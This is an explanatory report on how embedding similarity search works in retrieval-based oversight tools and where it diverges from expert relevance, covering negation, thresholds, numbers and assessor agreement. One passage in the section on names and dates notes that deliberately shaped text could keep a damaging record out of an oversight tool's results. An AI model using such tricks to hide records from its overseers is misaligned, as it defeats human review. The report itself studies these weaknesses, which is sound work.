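# Embedding Similarity and Expert Relevance in Retrieval-Based Oversight Tools

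## How embedding search works and how oversight tools use it

Embedding search finds text by meaning. A neural network converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, called its embedding, so that texts about similar things tend to get similar lists. To search, a program converts the question too and looks for the texts with the closest embeddings. Oversight tools check claims, conduct or the outputs of AI models, or help a person check them. Many of these tools rely on embedding search, and they can only work with the text it returns. A qualified person has to judge whether a text bears on the question under the standards of medicine, law or company policy. That judgment, called expert relevance, does not always agree with the closeness score the program calculates.

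### From documents to a ranked list

Before anyone asks a question, somebody has to choose the documents. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes how medical practitioners select clinical guidelines, journal articles and hospital protocols. Software then cuts each document into passages, usually paragraphs or pieces of a fixed length. *Information Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a chapter of a textbook on language processing (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example of pieces of 100 tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word.

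Cutting a document into passages separates each passage from the surrounding text. Juhasz, Dutia and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem immediately in *Responsible Retrieval Augmented Generation for Climate Decision Making from Documents*, when they asked experts to label passages from climate laws. A passage on the responsibilities of "the minister" may be exactly what the searcher wants, but if the minister's title appears two paragraphs earlier, neither the expert nor the software can determine from the passage alone whether it is relevant.

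Next, an embedding model, which its developers have trained on examples of texts that belong together, turns each passage into a vector, a list of often about a thousand numbers. The system does this once and stores the results. When a question (the query) arrives, the system embeds that as well and compares the query's vector with the stored ones. The usual yardstick is cosine similarity. With q for the query's vector and p for the passage's, each n numbers long, the formula is:

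cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|) = (q₁p₁ + … + qₙpₙ) / (√(q₁² + … + qₙ²) × √(p₁² + … + pₙ²))

For example, with two-number vectors, a query at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. A passage at (8, 6) also scores 0.96, because cosine depends only on direction and doubling every number doesn't change the direction. A passage at (4, −3) scores 0. Cosine ranges from −1 to 1, and if the system has already scaled all its vectors to length 1, it equals the numerator of the fraction.

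The program then sorts the passages by score and returns the k highest (the "top k"), where k is a number the designer picks. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) set k at 5 in *ComplianceNLP*, a system that compares financial regulations with a bank's own policies, and Kim and colleagues used 16. A top-k search returns k passages even when nothing in the collection is relevant to the question, so some tools set a minimum score, either instead of k or in addition to it. In collections with millions of passages, comparing the query with every vector would take too long, so systems use approximate nearest-neighbor search, which finds most of the closest vectors without measuring every distance.

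The search described so far encodes the query and the passage separately and compares only their vectors. Jurafsky and Martin call this a bi-encoder and point out that it gives up accuracy for speed. A more accurate model takes the query and a passage together as a single input, so its score can reflect how each word in one relates to each word in the other. Running such a model over a whole collection for every query would take far too much computation, so designers use it as a reranker. The fast search fetches, say, a hundred candidates, and the slow model reorders them. The reranker can lift a good passage from place 80 to place 2, but it can't recover one that the fast search missed.

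In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software pastes the retrieved passages into a language model's prompt, with an instruction to answer the question from them. Other tools show the list of passages to a person. Hagen, Mothe and colleagues note in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the report of a September 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, that researchers originally built retrieval models for human users, and that the result formats and evaluation methods developed for those users may not suit language models. A person who sees a poor list can rephrase the query or open the document and read on, but a model in the basic RAG set-up has only the k passages and what it learned in training. In newer set-ups, the model acts as an agent that decides when to search and can search again.

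### Matching words and matching meanings

Search by embeddings is called dense retrieval. An older method, lexical search, ranks passages by the words they share with the query. Its standard formula, BM25, adds up a score for each shared word. Rare words count more than common ones, each repetition adds less than the one before, and long passages score lower because they contain more words of every kind. Its weakness is what Jurafsky and Martin call the vocabulary mismatch problem: the searcher has to guess the words that the writer chose. A clause that mentions only "carriers" scores zero for the query "courier". Dense retrieval can match the two because the embeddings of near-synonyms lie close together. But it is less precise with exact identifiers, names and rare terms, which *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) lists as the things lexical search handles best.

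Many systems now run both embedding and lexical search and merge the results. Guo and colleagues add the two scores, weighting the dense score by 0.7 and the BM25 score by 0.3. Reciprocal rank fusion, which *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) describes, uses only each passage's rank in the two lists, so the scores don't need to be on the same scale. The gain from merging can be small. In the *Agent Zero Memory* experiment, an AI agent answering questions about long past conversations was right 95.2 percent of the time with both kinds of search, 94.0 percent with embeddings alone and 93.4 percent with lexical search alone.

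Lexical search remains useful. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) had GPT-5 answer 830 hard research questions using BM25 to search about 100,000 documents. It answered 74.6 percent correctly, compared with 73.0 percent for an earlier agent that used the same model with a strong embedding search and 58.3 percent for an earlier agent with BM25. Part of the improvement came from tuning the BM25 formula, but the new agent could also page through up to 1,000 ranked results, while the earlier ones got five at a time. The comparison therefore shows how well an agent can do with BM25 when it can look through many results, but not which method ranks better.

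### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how good a search's results are once someone has labeled the passages as relevant or not. Precision is the share of returned passages that are relevant. Recall is the share of relevant passages in the collection that the search returned. If a search returns ten passages, four of them relevant, and the collection holds sixteen relevant passages, its precision is 40 percent and its recall is 25 percent. Returning more passages never lowers recall but usually lowers precision.

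Recall is harder to measure than precision. An expert can measure precision by reading the passages the search returned. Measuring recall also requires knowing which relevant passages the search missed. The results don't show these, so someone has to read the whole collection, or at least a good sample of it.

### Three uses in oversight

The tools that matter for oversight put this machinery to three uses: grounding claims, checking conduct against a policy, and informing human reviewers.

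*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that answers scientific questions and grounds its claims, meaning it ties them to sources that support them. Ai2, the research institute behind the system, reports in *Now in Nature* (2026) that the journal *Nature* has accepted the work. The system covers 45 million open-access papers, split into 234 million passages of 250 words, each with its paper's title attached. For every question, it retrieves the 100 passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's and adds papers from a keyword search and a web search. A reranker then reorders the results, allowing at most three passages per paper and favoring papers that are cited often. It was trained on relevance scores of 1 to 5 from another language model, Llama 3 70B, rather than from scientists. A language model drafts an answer with citations, writes up to three comments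 on its draft, and searches again if a comment points to a gap. The same model then checks that the statements that need a source have one.

When an oversight tool judges conduct, the documents it searches are rules. Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025), in *Classification is a RAG problem*, describe the Contextual Policy Engine, a content moderation system from the company Contextual AI. It stores a written hate speech policy in pieces, finds the pieces that match a post by embedding search and reranking, and passes them to a language model, which returns a verdict, the type of violation and an explanation. To protect a new group, the operator edits the policy without retraining any model. On HateCheck, a standard set of 3,728 test posts, about 98 percent of the verdicts were correct. That figure measures only the verdicts, and only for one policy on one subject. Willats and colleagues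 warn that the search may miss the most relevant sections when policy documents are extensive.

Other systems for checking conduct rely on similarity to different degrees. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu that uses a library of 40,000 past decisions instead of rules. The system finds the 16 cases most similar to a new post, and each case votes for its own label if its cosine similarity to the post reaches a threshold set for that case. If no case reaches its threshold, the post goes to a human moderator. No language model weighs the cases after the search, so the embeddings almost entirely determine the outcome. *When Retrieval Metrics Mislead* (Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) studies a setup closer to the oversight of AI systems. Before an airline's customer-service agent takes an action, a classifier receives a retrieved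 rule and the facts of the case and predicts whether the action may proceed, needs more checking or should stop.

In the third use, the tool finds text for a person to read before making a decision. The Ministry of Justice's *nDelius Contact Log Semantic Search*, a public record from October 2025, describes a tool for British probation officers, who search years of case notes on one offender, for example before a risk assessment. The old keyword search found only the exact words typed in, plus any synonyms and acronyms that staff had added to a dictionary by hand, so it could miss a note that used different wording. The new search combines BM25 with embeddings of 1,024 numbers and returns every note above a set score. About 1,000 people use it daily. The officer reads the notes, decides which are relevant, and can still go through the whole log by hand.

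The ministry tested the tool against labels made by officers, which few developers of such tools collect. The combined search did best, and performance varied with the search term. The labels covered five terms: accommodation, domestic abuse, police, safeguarding, and alcohol or drugs. These are broad subjects, for which the notes about the topic and the relevant notes are nearly the same. The test is weaker evidence of how the tool handles a narrow question whose answer depends on a single note.

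### An invented example: the customer's address

An invented case shows how a search can go wrong when the question is narrow. A company's AI assistant has given a customer's address to a delivery firm, and a reviewer asks the company's oversight tool whether that was allowed. The tool scores the eight passages in its document collection by cosine similarity and returns the top five. An expert in the company's data rules has labeled all eight.

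| Rank | Passage | Similarity | Expert label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rule on disclosing data to other customers | 0.86 | Irrelevant |
| 2 | Delivery FAQ | 0.84 | Irrelevant |
| 3 | The same disclosure rule, from a foreign subsidiary | 0.83 | Irrelevant |
| 4 | Clause on sharing data with processors | 0.71 | Relevant |
| 5 | Definition that makes carriers processors | 0.52 | Relevant |
| 6 | Exception for protected accounts | 0.44 | Relevant |
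| 7 | Rule on passwords | 0.35 | Irrelevant |
| 8 | Rule on parking | 0.20 | Irrelevant |

The three highest scores belong to distractors, passages that are similar to the query but that the expert judges irrelevant. A delivery firm is not another customer, the FAQ explains how parcels travel but does not permit any disclosure, and the subsidiary's rule does not bind this company. The clause in fourth place lets the assistant share customer data with processors, which are firms that handle data on the company's behalf. The definition in fifth place is needed to establish that a delivery firm counts as a processor. Together, these two passages permit the disclosure unless the customer's account is protected, in which case the exception in sixth place forbids it.

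Two of the five returned passages are relevant, so precision is 40 percent. There are three relevant passages in total, so recall is 67 percent. A model or person working from this list would find a clause and a definition that together point to "allowed". None of the five passages indicates that protected accounts exist, so the reader has no reason to check whether this customer has one. A reranker that received only these five passages could move the clause and the definition to the top, but the third relevant passage would still be missing.

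The search would have returned the exception with k set to six, but with k set to three, or with a minimum score of 0.8, the reviewer would have seen only distractors. Someone has to choose these settings before the question arrives, and the scores don't show that the exception matters, since its 0.44 is closer to the password rule's 0.35 than to the 0.71 of the clause it overrides.

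## What an embedding similarity score measures

In the invented search for a rule on customer addresses, the exception that could decide the case scored 0.44, while a rule that did not apply scored 0.86. Real embedding models also produce scores like these, mostly because of what their developers trained them to do.

### How training sets the score

Developers usually start from a large set of pairs, each with a query and a passage that someone has counted as a match for it (the positive). At each step, the training program takes a batch of pairs, computes embeddings with the current model, and compares each query with its positive and with several negatives, which are passages that count as non-matches. The easiest negatives to get are the positives of the other queries in the batch, since these almost always concern something else. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer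 LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) also describes hard negatives. To find one, the program runs the query as a search and takes a high-ranking passage that nobody has labeled as a match. Some of these passages are in fact relevant but unlabeled because no annotator looked at them.

The program then calculates a loss, a number that is small when the positive scores well above the negatives. The usual formula, called InfoNCE, is:

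L = −log( exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(sₘ/τ)) )

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the query and its positive, and s₁ to sₘ are the query's similarities to the m negatives. The temperature, τ, is a small number that the developer sets. The fraction is the positive's share of the total. After each batch, the program adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the loss.

Suppose the positive scores 0.8, one negative 0.7 and another 0.3. At a temperature of 0.05, the positive's share is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. The close negative's share is 0.12 and the distant one's is 0.00004. A training step pushes each negative's score down in proportion to its share, so nearly all of the push falls on the close negative. At a temperature of 1, the three shares would be 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24, and about 40% of the push would fall on the distant negative, whose score is already low.

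With enough training data, the score reflects how much more often passages like the one being scored appear as matches for the query than as negatives. As Huang and colleagues point out, anything that helps distinguish matches from negatives can therefore affect the score. The formula has no term for truth, authority or professional standards.

Many embedding models learn from web-search matches. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 embedding models, eight of which learned from MS MARCO, a collection of real web queries and passages that answer them. Besides whether a passage answers a query, a lawyer wants to know whether it binds a particular company and whether a later rule has replaced it. Web-search labels rarely include that information.

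The score depends on which pairs of texts the model was trained to treat as matches. The developers of Contriever, an older embedding model, first trained it without queries, counting two pieces of the same document as a match. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) reports that this version had a recall of 41 percent in its top ten results on a set of factual questions, while a version with further training on MS MARCO reached 71 percent. Developers can also define a match more strictly. *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes training in which a passage counts as a match only if it entails a claim derived from the question, since two legal passages can share a topic while only one supports the answer.

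### Similar text and useful text

Developers train some embedding models to recognize sentences with similar meanings and others to match questions with passages that answer them. *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (Tatar and Şener, 2026) distinguishes between these objectives. The sentence most similar to a question is usually another question, which doesn't help someone who wants an answer.

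Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ELITE*, tested what happens when a text copies the wording of a question without helping to answer it. They took questions about novels and had a language model write two kinds of clue: real clues, which help to answer the question, and false clues, which imitate its sentence structure but contain nothing relevant. They then measured the similarity of each kind to the question, and added random sentences from the novels for comparison. These are the average scores for questions about characters:

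| Embedding model | Real clue | False clue with copied wording | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| mxbai-embed-large | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| NV-Embed-v1 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Jina v3, text-matching version | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Jina v3, retrieval version | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

In the first three rows, the false clues score higher than the real ones, as they did for the other two question types in the test. With NV-Embed-v1, the real clues scored slightly below random sentences. Of the two versions of Jina v3, only the retrieval version embeds questions and answers differently, and it scored the real clues highest for two of the three question types. On the third type, which takes several steps of reasoning, the false clues scored slightly higher, at 0.20 against 0.18. These scores are averages over clues written by a language model, so they don't show how often a real search would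 return the wrong passage.

### What a score of 0.8 means

The training formula gives no reason to expect a score of 0.8 to mean the same thing for every query, though using a fixed minimum score relies on this. If all of a query's scores rise by 0.1, every exponential in the fraction grows by the same factor, which cancels, so the loss stays the same. Training controls how far the positive's score is above the negatives' scores for one query, but does little to fix the general level of those scores.

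The typical level of similarity scores also differs between models. In the ELITE test, random sentences averaged 0.45 with the text-matching version of Jina v3, while real clues averaged 0.32 with the retrieval version. A minimum score of 0.4 would let in many random sentences with the text-matching version and exclude many real clues with the retrieval version. *From Topology to Retrieval* (Rottach, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) compared the geometry of 27 embedding models and found that they clustered by model family, which is another reason not to reuse one model's threshold for another.

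Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, had earlier worked out a more extreme case using simple recommender models, which give every user and every item a vector and learn from the dot product of the two. If two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), their cosine similarity is 0. Multiplying the first number in every item's vector by 10 and dividing the first number in every user's vector by 10 leaves all the dot products between users and items unchanged, so the model makes the same predictions. But the two items' vectors are now (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine similarity is 0.98.

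Under one of the two training methods Steck and colleagues analyzed, nothing favors either version of the embeddings, so the cosine is arbitrary. They proved this only for linear models. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) extends the point to every reversible linear change of coordinates. Developers of text embedding models often train on the cosine itself, which is one of the remedies Steck and colleagues suggest and removes this particular source of arbitrariness.

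LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular toolkits for building RAG systems, let developers discard passages that score below a fixed threshold. This assumes that a high score signals a successful search. *The Magnitude Mirage* (Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) tested that assumption with ten neural search models and BM25 on 28 datasets. A search counted as successful if the first 25 results contained at least one relevant document. The paper measured how well the top score separated successes from failures using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher top score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

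On ordinary topical searches, the best models reached about 0.75. On BRIGHT, a set of queries that take reasoning to match with a document, all 11 methods fell between 0.52 and 0.61, so the top score carried almost no information. The drop from the first score to the 25th was more informative, because a passage that fits tends to score well above the others, while a failed search often returns nearly equal scores. Even so, it reached at most 0.65 on BRIGHT.

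Holdcroft and colleagues also had a language model answer 1,384 BRIGHT questions from the top five documents. Averaged over the search methods, it was right 63.5 percent of the time. Accuracy was only 65.8 percent on the tenth of questions with the highest top scores, but 74.1 percent on the tenth with the largest drop in score. Their definition of success is generous for oversight, since the address search would have counted as a success with one relevant clause in the list and the exception missing.

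Tatar and Şener tried replacing the similarity score with a direct judgment of relevance. For each of 300 scientific claims, they used BGE-M3, a widely used embedding model, to find the 50 closest documents in a collection of 5,183. They then asked two commercial models whether each document contained information relevant to assessing the claim, including information against it. Each model returned a probability, which they used to reorder the documents.

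The measure was nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents rank near the top of the first ten. The score was 0.641 with similarity alone, 0.754 with OpenAI's model and 0.780 with Jev, a model from another provider. When the relevant documents were instead mixed with randomly chosen ones, similarity alone reached 0.899. Similarity was good at separating documents on a claim's topic from unrelated ones, but much weaker at identifying the relevant documents among those on the same topic.

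With Jev, the extra step cost about a sixth of a cent per claim and took about three seconds, compared with less than a tenth of a second for the embedding search. The probabilities don't yet provide a ready-made threshold, because Tatar and Şener didn't test whether 80 percent of documents with a probability of 0.8 are relevant, and their experiment used only one dataset.

### Negation and exclusion

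A single "not" can reverse a passage's meaning while leaving most of its wording unchanged. *NevIR* (2023) introduced a test for this using pairs of passages that differ only in a negation, such as one describing a locked box and another describing an unlocked box. Each pair comes with two queries, one matching each passage. A model passes only if it ranks the right passage first for both queries, so random ordering passes 25 percent of the time. When van den Elsen and colleagues repeated the test, the embedding models from the original study passed on only 7 to 11 percent of the pairs. They did worse than chance because they tended to rank the same passage first for both queries, which guarantees a fail.

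More recent models still give nearly equal scores to opposite statements. Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, had a language model reverse one claim in each document and leave the rest unchanged. In one example, a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" in the original and "often remains elevated" in the edited version. They collected about 63,000 such pairs. Where the edit changed less than 2 percent of the text, Qwen3-Embedding-8B gave the original the higher score in 58 percent of the pairs it was tested on, and a 2026 model from Jina did so in 56 percent. The two scores typically differed by 0.01 or less.

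BM25 favored the original in 84 percent of these close pairs. But the queries were general topics that didn't specify either side of the claim, so neither version was a better answer. The experiment shows how little a reversal moves an embedding. BM25 doesn't account for negation either, and an edit can change its score just by adding or removing a word that the query contains. In a test on Indian government regulations, *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that BM25's top five results contained only 45 percent of the evidence needed for negative questions, its worst result for any question type. These questions were also among the hardest for most of the embedding models.

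Searchers sometimes specify in a query what they don't want. Kim, Myung and Han (2026), in *E-SENS*, used 3,452 such queries. In one, the searcher wants the location of Friday Harbor Airport but no mention of Dayton International Airport. Four embedding models put the right document in the top five for about 94 percent of the queries. But the top five also included the excluded document for 73 to 74 percent of the queries with the two Qwen3 models, and for 88 to 89 percent with the two OpenAI models.

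The query names the unwanted airport, so the search returns documents about it. Kim, Myung and Han tested a correction that fits this explanation. They had a language model extract the excluded part of the query, then subtracted 0.3 times each document's similarity to that part from the document's score. With the larger Qwen3 model, this cut the share of queries with an excluded document in the top five from 74 to 43 percent and hardly changed how often the right document appeared. A reviewer who asks an uncorrected tool for disclosures made without the customer's consent may similarly get passages about disclosures made with consent.

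### Exceptions and conditions

An exception that determines the answer to a question may share few words with that question. The closest available test concerns later documents that cancel earlier ones. In an example from *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026), an engineer asks whether a security flaw in lodash, a software library, is still unpatched. The original warning contains the library's name, the type of flaw and a statement that no fix is available. The note announcing the fix refers to a new release and a version number, and it ranks 420th of 2,300 documents by similarity to the question.

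Bacellar counted a search as correct only if the top five results supported the right answer and, when they included a canceled document, also included the later document that canceled it. Dense retrieval met this standard for 27 percent of queries about security flaws and 6 percent of queries about US drug approvals and recalls. In 39 percent of the cases where a patch existed, GPT-4o-mini answered from the retrieved documents that none did. Bacellar chose fields in which the later document uses a different vocabulary, so these rates show how badly similarity search can do in such fields, not how common the problem is. The test covers whole documents rather than exception clauses within a policy, but the wording of such a clause can differ just as much from that of the question.

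Embeddings can also lose a condition stated in the query. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) reports that a search of image captions for "purple flower" returned captions about purple butterflies.

### Numbers, dates and names

Embeddings often fail to capture whether a number is above or below a threshold, and policies contain many thresholds. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For the question of who owns over 15 percent of a company, one answer gives an investor a 20 percent stake and the other a 5 percent stake. Across 13 embedding models, the right answer had the higher similarity 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models averaged 62 percent with decimals such as 0.8, but did no better than chance with four-digit whole numbers.

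Deng and colleagues left dates out of their test because comparing them is more complex. Holdcroft and colleagues provide indirect evidence about dates, since 12 of their datasets contain questions with a time condition. A document can cover the right subject but the wrong period and still get a high score. On these questions, a Qwen embedding model's top score separated successful from failed searches with an AUROC of 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

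Spelling a name differently lowers the score, even when the person is the same. Fayyaz and colleagues asked when Seyhun was born, and the models gave a higher score to a passage that spelled the name "Seyhun" than to the same passage with "Seyhoun". An exact match can also raise the score of a passage that doesn't answer the question. For a question about who published the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the models gave a higher score to a short text that repeated the title than to a longer one that named the publisher.

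The models also gave higher scores to short passages and to passages that mentioned the answer early. When Fayyaz and colleagues combined these features in a text without the answer, even the best model chose the passage with the answer less than 10 percent of the time. They built those texts to mislead, so ordinary documents should cause fewer errors. But someone who wanted to keep a damaging record out of an oversight tool's results could use the same tricks.

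### Preference for machine-written text

Training on relevance labels can also teach a model to favor a style of writing. Huang and colleagues tested 13 search models on 14 datasets containing human-written passages and a language model's versions of them. They compared how much of each model's top five results came from each source. Five models trained mainly on relevance labels favored the machine-written versions on nearly every dataset. Five general-purpose embedding models had mixed results, and one of them strongly favored human text on most datasets.

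To test the cause, they took models trained without relevance labels and trained them further on MS MARCO. On that dataset, Contriever moved from 0.28 to 0.01 and SimCSE from 0.38 to −0.05. Only this training changed each model, so the result is good evidence that the labels cause the shift.

Huang and colleagues trace the bias toward machine-written text to the training data. Passages that annotators marked as relevant are more fluent, on average, than the rest of the collection, as is machine-written text, so a model can learn to treat fluency as a sign of relevance. When the negatives came only from passages that were relevant to other queries, and so were about equally fluent, the average preference was −0.02. When they came only from a search of the whole collection, it was −0.11. The first method produced a smaller bias but a less accurate search. Fluency alone explains little, because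 its correlation with the scores was at most about 0.03 in size.

A collection may hold both original incident notes and a language model's summaries of them. Some embedding models may rank the summaries above the notes, so a reviewer who wants the original record has to look further down the list.

### What newer models have improved

Newer embedding models handle negation better than the ones in the original NevIR study. Van den Elsen and colleagues measured 22.6 percent for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, still below chance, and 39 percent for GritLM, a model trained to generate text as well as embed it. Size explains only part of the gain, because other models about as large as GritLM stayed below 20 percent. The best result, 77.3 percent, came from OpenAI's o3-mini, which read the query and both passages together.

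In *Preference Is Not Position*, Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) put the NevIR passages into longer result lists. They combined a recent Qwen3 embedding model with two kinds of word-based search, giving the embeddings 70 percent of the weight. This mix ranked the right passage of a pair higher for 52 percent of queries, where guessing gives 50 percent. After a language model read the query with each of the top 20 passages and graded them, the figure was 77 percent. The remaining weakness therefore seems to lie in comparing separate embeddings, at least for the embedding model they used.

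On queries that exclude something, the Qwen3 models returned fewer unwanted documents than the OpenAI models, but the 4-billion-parameter version did no better than the 0.6-billion one. On numbers, embedding models built on large language models averaged 56 percent, against 51 percent for older designs. NV-Embed-v2 reached 74 percent with decimals such as 0.8 but performed at chance with four-digit numbers. In the ELITE test, training specifically for retrieval reduced the effect of copied wording.

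Progress is less evident on documents that cancel earlier ones, where Bacellar found that larger embedding models did worse. Fayyaz and colleagues' results on names and passage length come from models released between about 2021 and 2023, so they are a weak guide to how current models behave.

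## What experts mean by relevance and how far they agree

Unlike the tests of negation, numbers and canceled documents, questions for an oversight tool often have no right answer that nearly everyone would accept. Two qualified people can agree on what a passage means and still disagree about whether it is relevant, because the word "relevant" covers several different relations between a passage and a question.

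### Four meanings of "relevant"

In a review of three decades of research, Saracevic (2007) distinguishes five kinds of relevance. System relevance is the match a search program calculates between a query and a text, such as an embedding score. The other four are topical relevance (a shared subject), cognitive relevance (a fit with what the searcher knows and can take in), situational relevance (usefulness for a task or decision) and affective relevance (a fit with the searcher's goals and feelings).

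For oversight, it helps to divide relevance differently, by asking whether a passage is on the topic, supports a claim, has authority over the case, and is useful to the reader now. The invented search about a customer's address illustrates how a passage can meet some of these criteria but not others.

A passage is on topic if it is about the same subject as the question. The delivery FAQ is on topic but doesn't support the claim that the assistant was allowed to disclose the address.

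In 1971, William Cooper gave a strict account of support, which he called logical relevance. A sentence is relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of premises from which an answer follows, meaning that the answer no longer follows if any premise is removed. In the address search, "allowed" follows from the clause on processors and the definition of carriers together but from neither alone, so both are relevant. The definition supports the answer but is not about customers or addresses, so a search by topic can rank it low. Cooper also counted premises for the opposite answer, so the exception is relevant too, in combination with a record showing that the account is protected.

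Logic alone isn't enough to distinguish a rule that binds the company from one that doesn't. Suppose the collection also holds last year's policy, which says "Staff may give customers' addresses to couriers." The answer "allowed" follows directly from that sentence, but the sentence has no authority because the company has since replaced the policy. Saracevic's list has no separate entry for authority. The closest item is information quality, one of several criteria for cognitive relevance.

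Usefulness depends on the reader. In 1973, Patrick Wilson revised Cooper's definition to account for the searcher's situation, goals and existing knowledge, and called the result situational relevance. His definition also includes evidence that makes a conclusion more likely without proving it, as most clinical studies and case notes do. A second copy of the processor clause in a staff handbook would be on topic, support the answer and be in force, but a reviewer who had already read the first copy would learn nothing from it. In a top-five search, it would also take a place from another passage.

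Information scientists disagree about whether these notions build on one another. Dagobert Soergel treated being on topic as the foundation. He held that a passage is useful only if it can help answer the question, the reader can understand it, and it adds something new. Others hold that a text can be relevant without being on topic. Saracevic cites Swanson and Smalheiser, who connected medical findings from unrelated literatures. Clinical tests later confirmed those connections. The exception for protected accounts is a simpler example, because it decides the question without being about deliveries. Saracevic adds that people with more expertise are better at seeing such connections, while people with little expertise judge relevance much as a machine does. If that is right, expert labels should differ from similarity scores more often than lay labels do.

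### How a definition becomes a label

Measuring relevance requires turning one of these notions into an instruction. The best-known instructions come from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 1992 to compare search systems on shared collections. *Overview of TREC 2007* (Voorhees, 2007) describes the traditional instruction. Assessors imagine they are writing a report on the subject and mark a document as relevant if they would use any information in it. They ignore how many other documents contain the same information, so the duplicate clause would count as relevant.

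A source's authority matters only if the search description requires it. In one search, for blogs about mutual funds, the description said that specific recommendations counted only with supporting evidence or facts from known news or corporate sources. Most of the NIST assessors at the time were retired intelligence analysts, and they were trained for each task. *Don’t Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) describes a typical team as six contractors working for two to four weeks.

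The 2019 Deep Learning track, usually called TREC-DL 2019, used short passages and real web queries from MS MARCO, such as "do goldfish grow", with no description of what the searcher needed. Assessors graded each passage from 0 to 3. The table applies that scale to the address search, including last year's policy. Its grades are what a careful assessor with no knowledge of the company might give.

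| TREC grade | Meaning | Passage in the address search | Company expert's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, perfectly relevant | Dedicated to the query, with the exact answer | Last year's rule on couriers | Irrelevant |
| 2, highly relevant | Some answer, perhaps unclear or buried in other material | Current clause on processors | Relevant |
| 1, related | Seems related but doesn't answer the query | Delivery FAQ | Irrelevant |
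| 0, irrelevant | Nothing to do with the query | Exception for protected accounts | Relevant |

The scale suits web search, where the searcher mostly wants a passage that answers the query by itself. It has no grade for a passage that gives the right answer under the wrong rule, or for one that matters only when combined with other passages.

Specialists tend to judge relevance by how useful the information will be to them. In medicine, William Hersh argued in 1994 that topical relevance is a poor measure of a search system's effect on its users. *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results* (Saracevic, 2008) recounts a 1985 study by Blair and Maron in which the two principal defense attorneys in a corporate lawsuit judged search results from 40,000 documents. Paralegals repeated each search until the attorneys had enough to defend the suit on the point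 it covered. By the attorneys' own labels, precision was 79 percent, but recall, estimated from samples of the documents not returned, was only 20 percent. The system matched words, not embeddings, but an expert using any search tool can be satisfied with a list that leaves out most of the relevant material.

### Measuring agreement

In 1956, C. D. Gull reported the first recorded test of search systems, which failed because the judges couldn't agree on which documents were relevant. Two groups with rival indexing methods each searched 15,000 documents for the same 98 requests and judged the results. After seeing each other's choices and trying to reconcile them, they still agreed on only 30.9 percent. Saracevic writes that because of this result, researchers have since used a single judge for each question. Most benchmarks therefore have one label per passage and don't record disagreement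 between judges.

Voorhees measured agreement between assessors in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*. Two assessors, in addition to the original assessor, judged a sample of the documents for 49 TREC topics. On average, the documents that all three called relevant made up 30 percent of those that at least one called relevant. This overlap was 33 percent in a second experiment, which used judgments from the University of Waterloo.

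Such figures are hard to interpret without knowing how the measure works. Suppose two experts label 100 passages. They agree that 10 are relevant and 70 are irrelevant, and each calls another 10 relevant that the other rejects. Their overlap is 10 of the 30 passages that at least one of them called relevant, or 33 percent. But they gave the same label to 80 passages, so their raw agreement is 80 percent. Raw agreement is higher because it counts the passages both experts rejected, which overlap ignores, even though two people who reject most passages will often agree by chance.

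Cohen's kappa corrects for that luck. With pₒ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement expected by chance, the formula is:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Each expert in the example calls 20 percent of the passages relevant. If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would agree on 68 percent of the passages (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A variant called Fleiss' kappa handles three or more assessors.

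Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead of agreement. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. In the example, 1 − 0.20/0.32 is again about 0.38. Alpha can be used when labels are missing, and it can give larger disagreements more weight. With squared distances on the TREC scale, a disagreement between 0 and 3 counts nine times as much as one between 0 and 1. Basic kappa gives both the same weight, so it can make graded labels look less consistent than they are.

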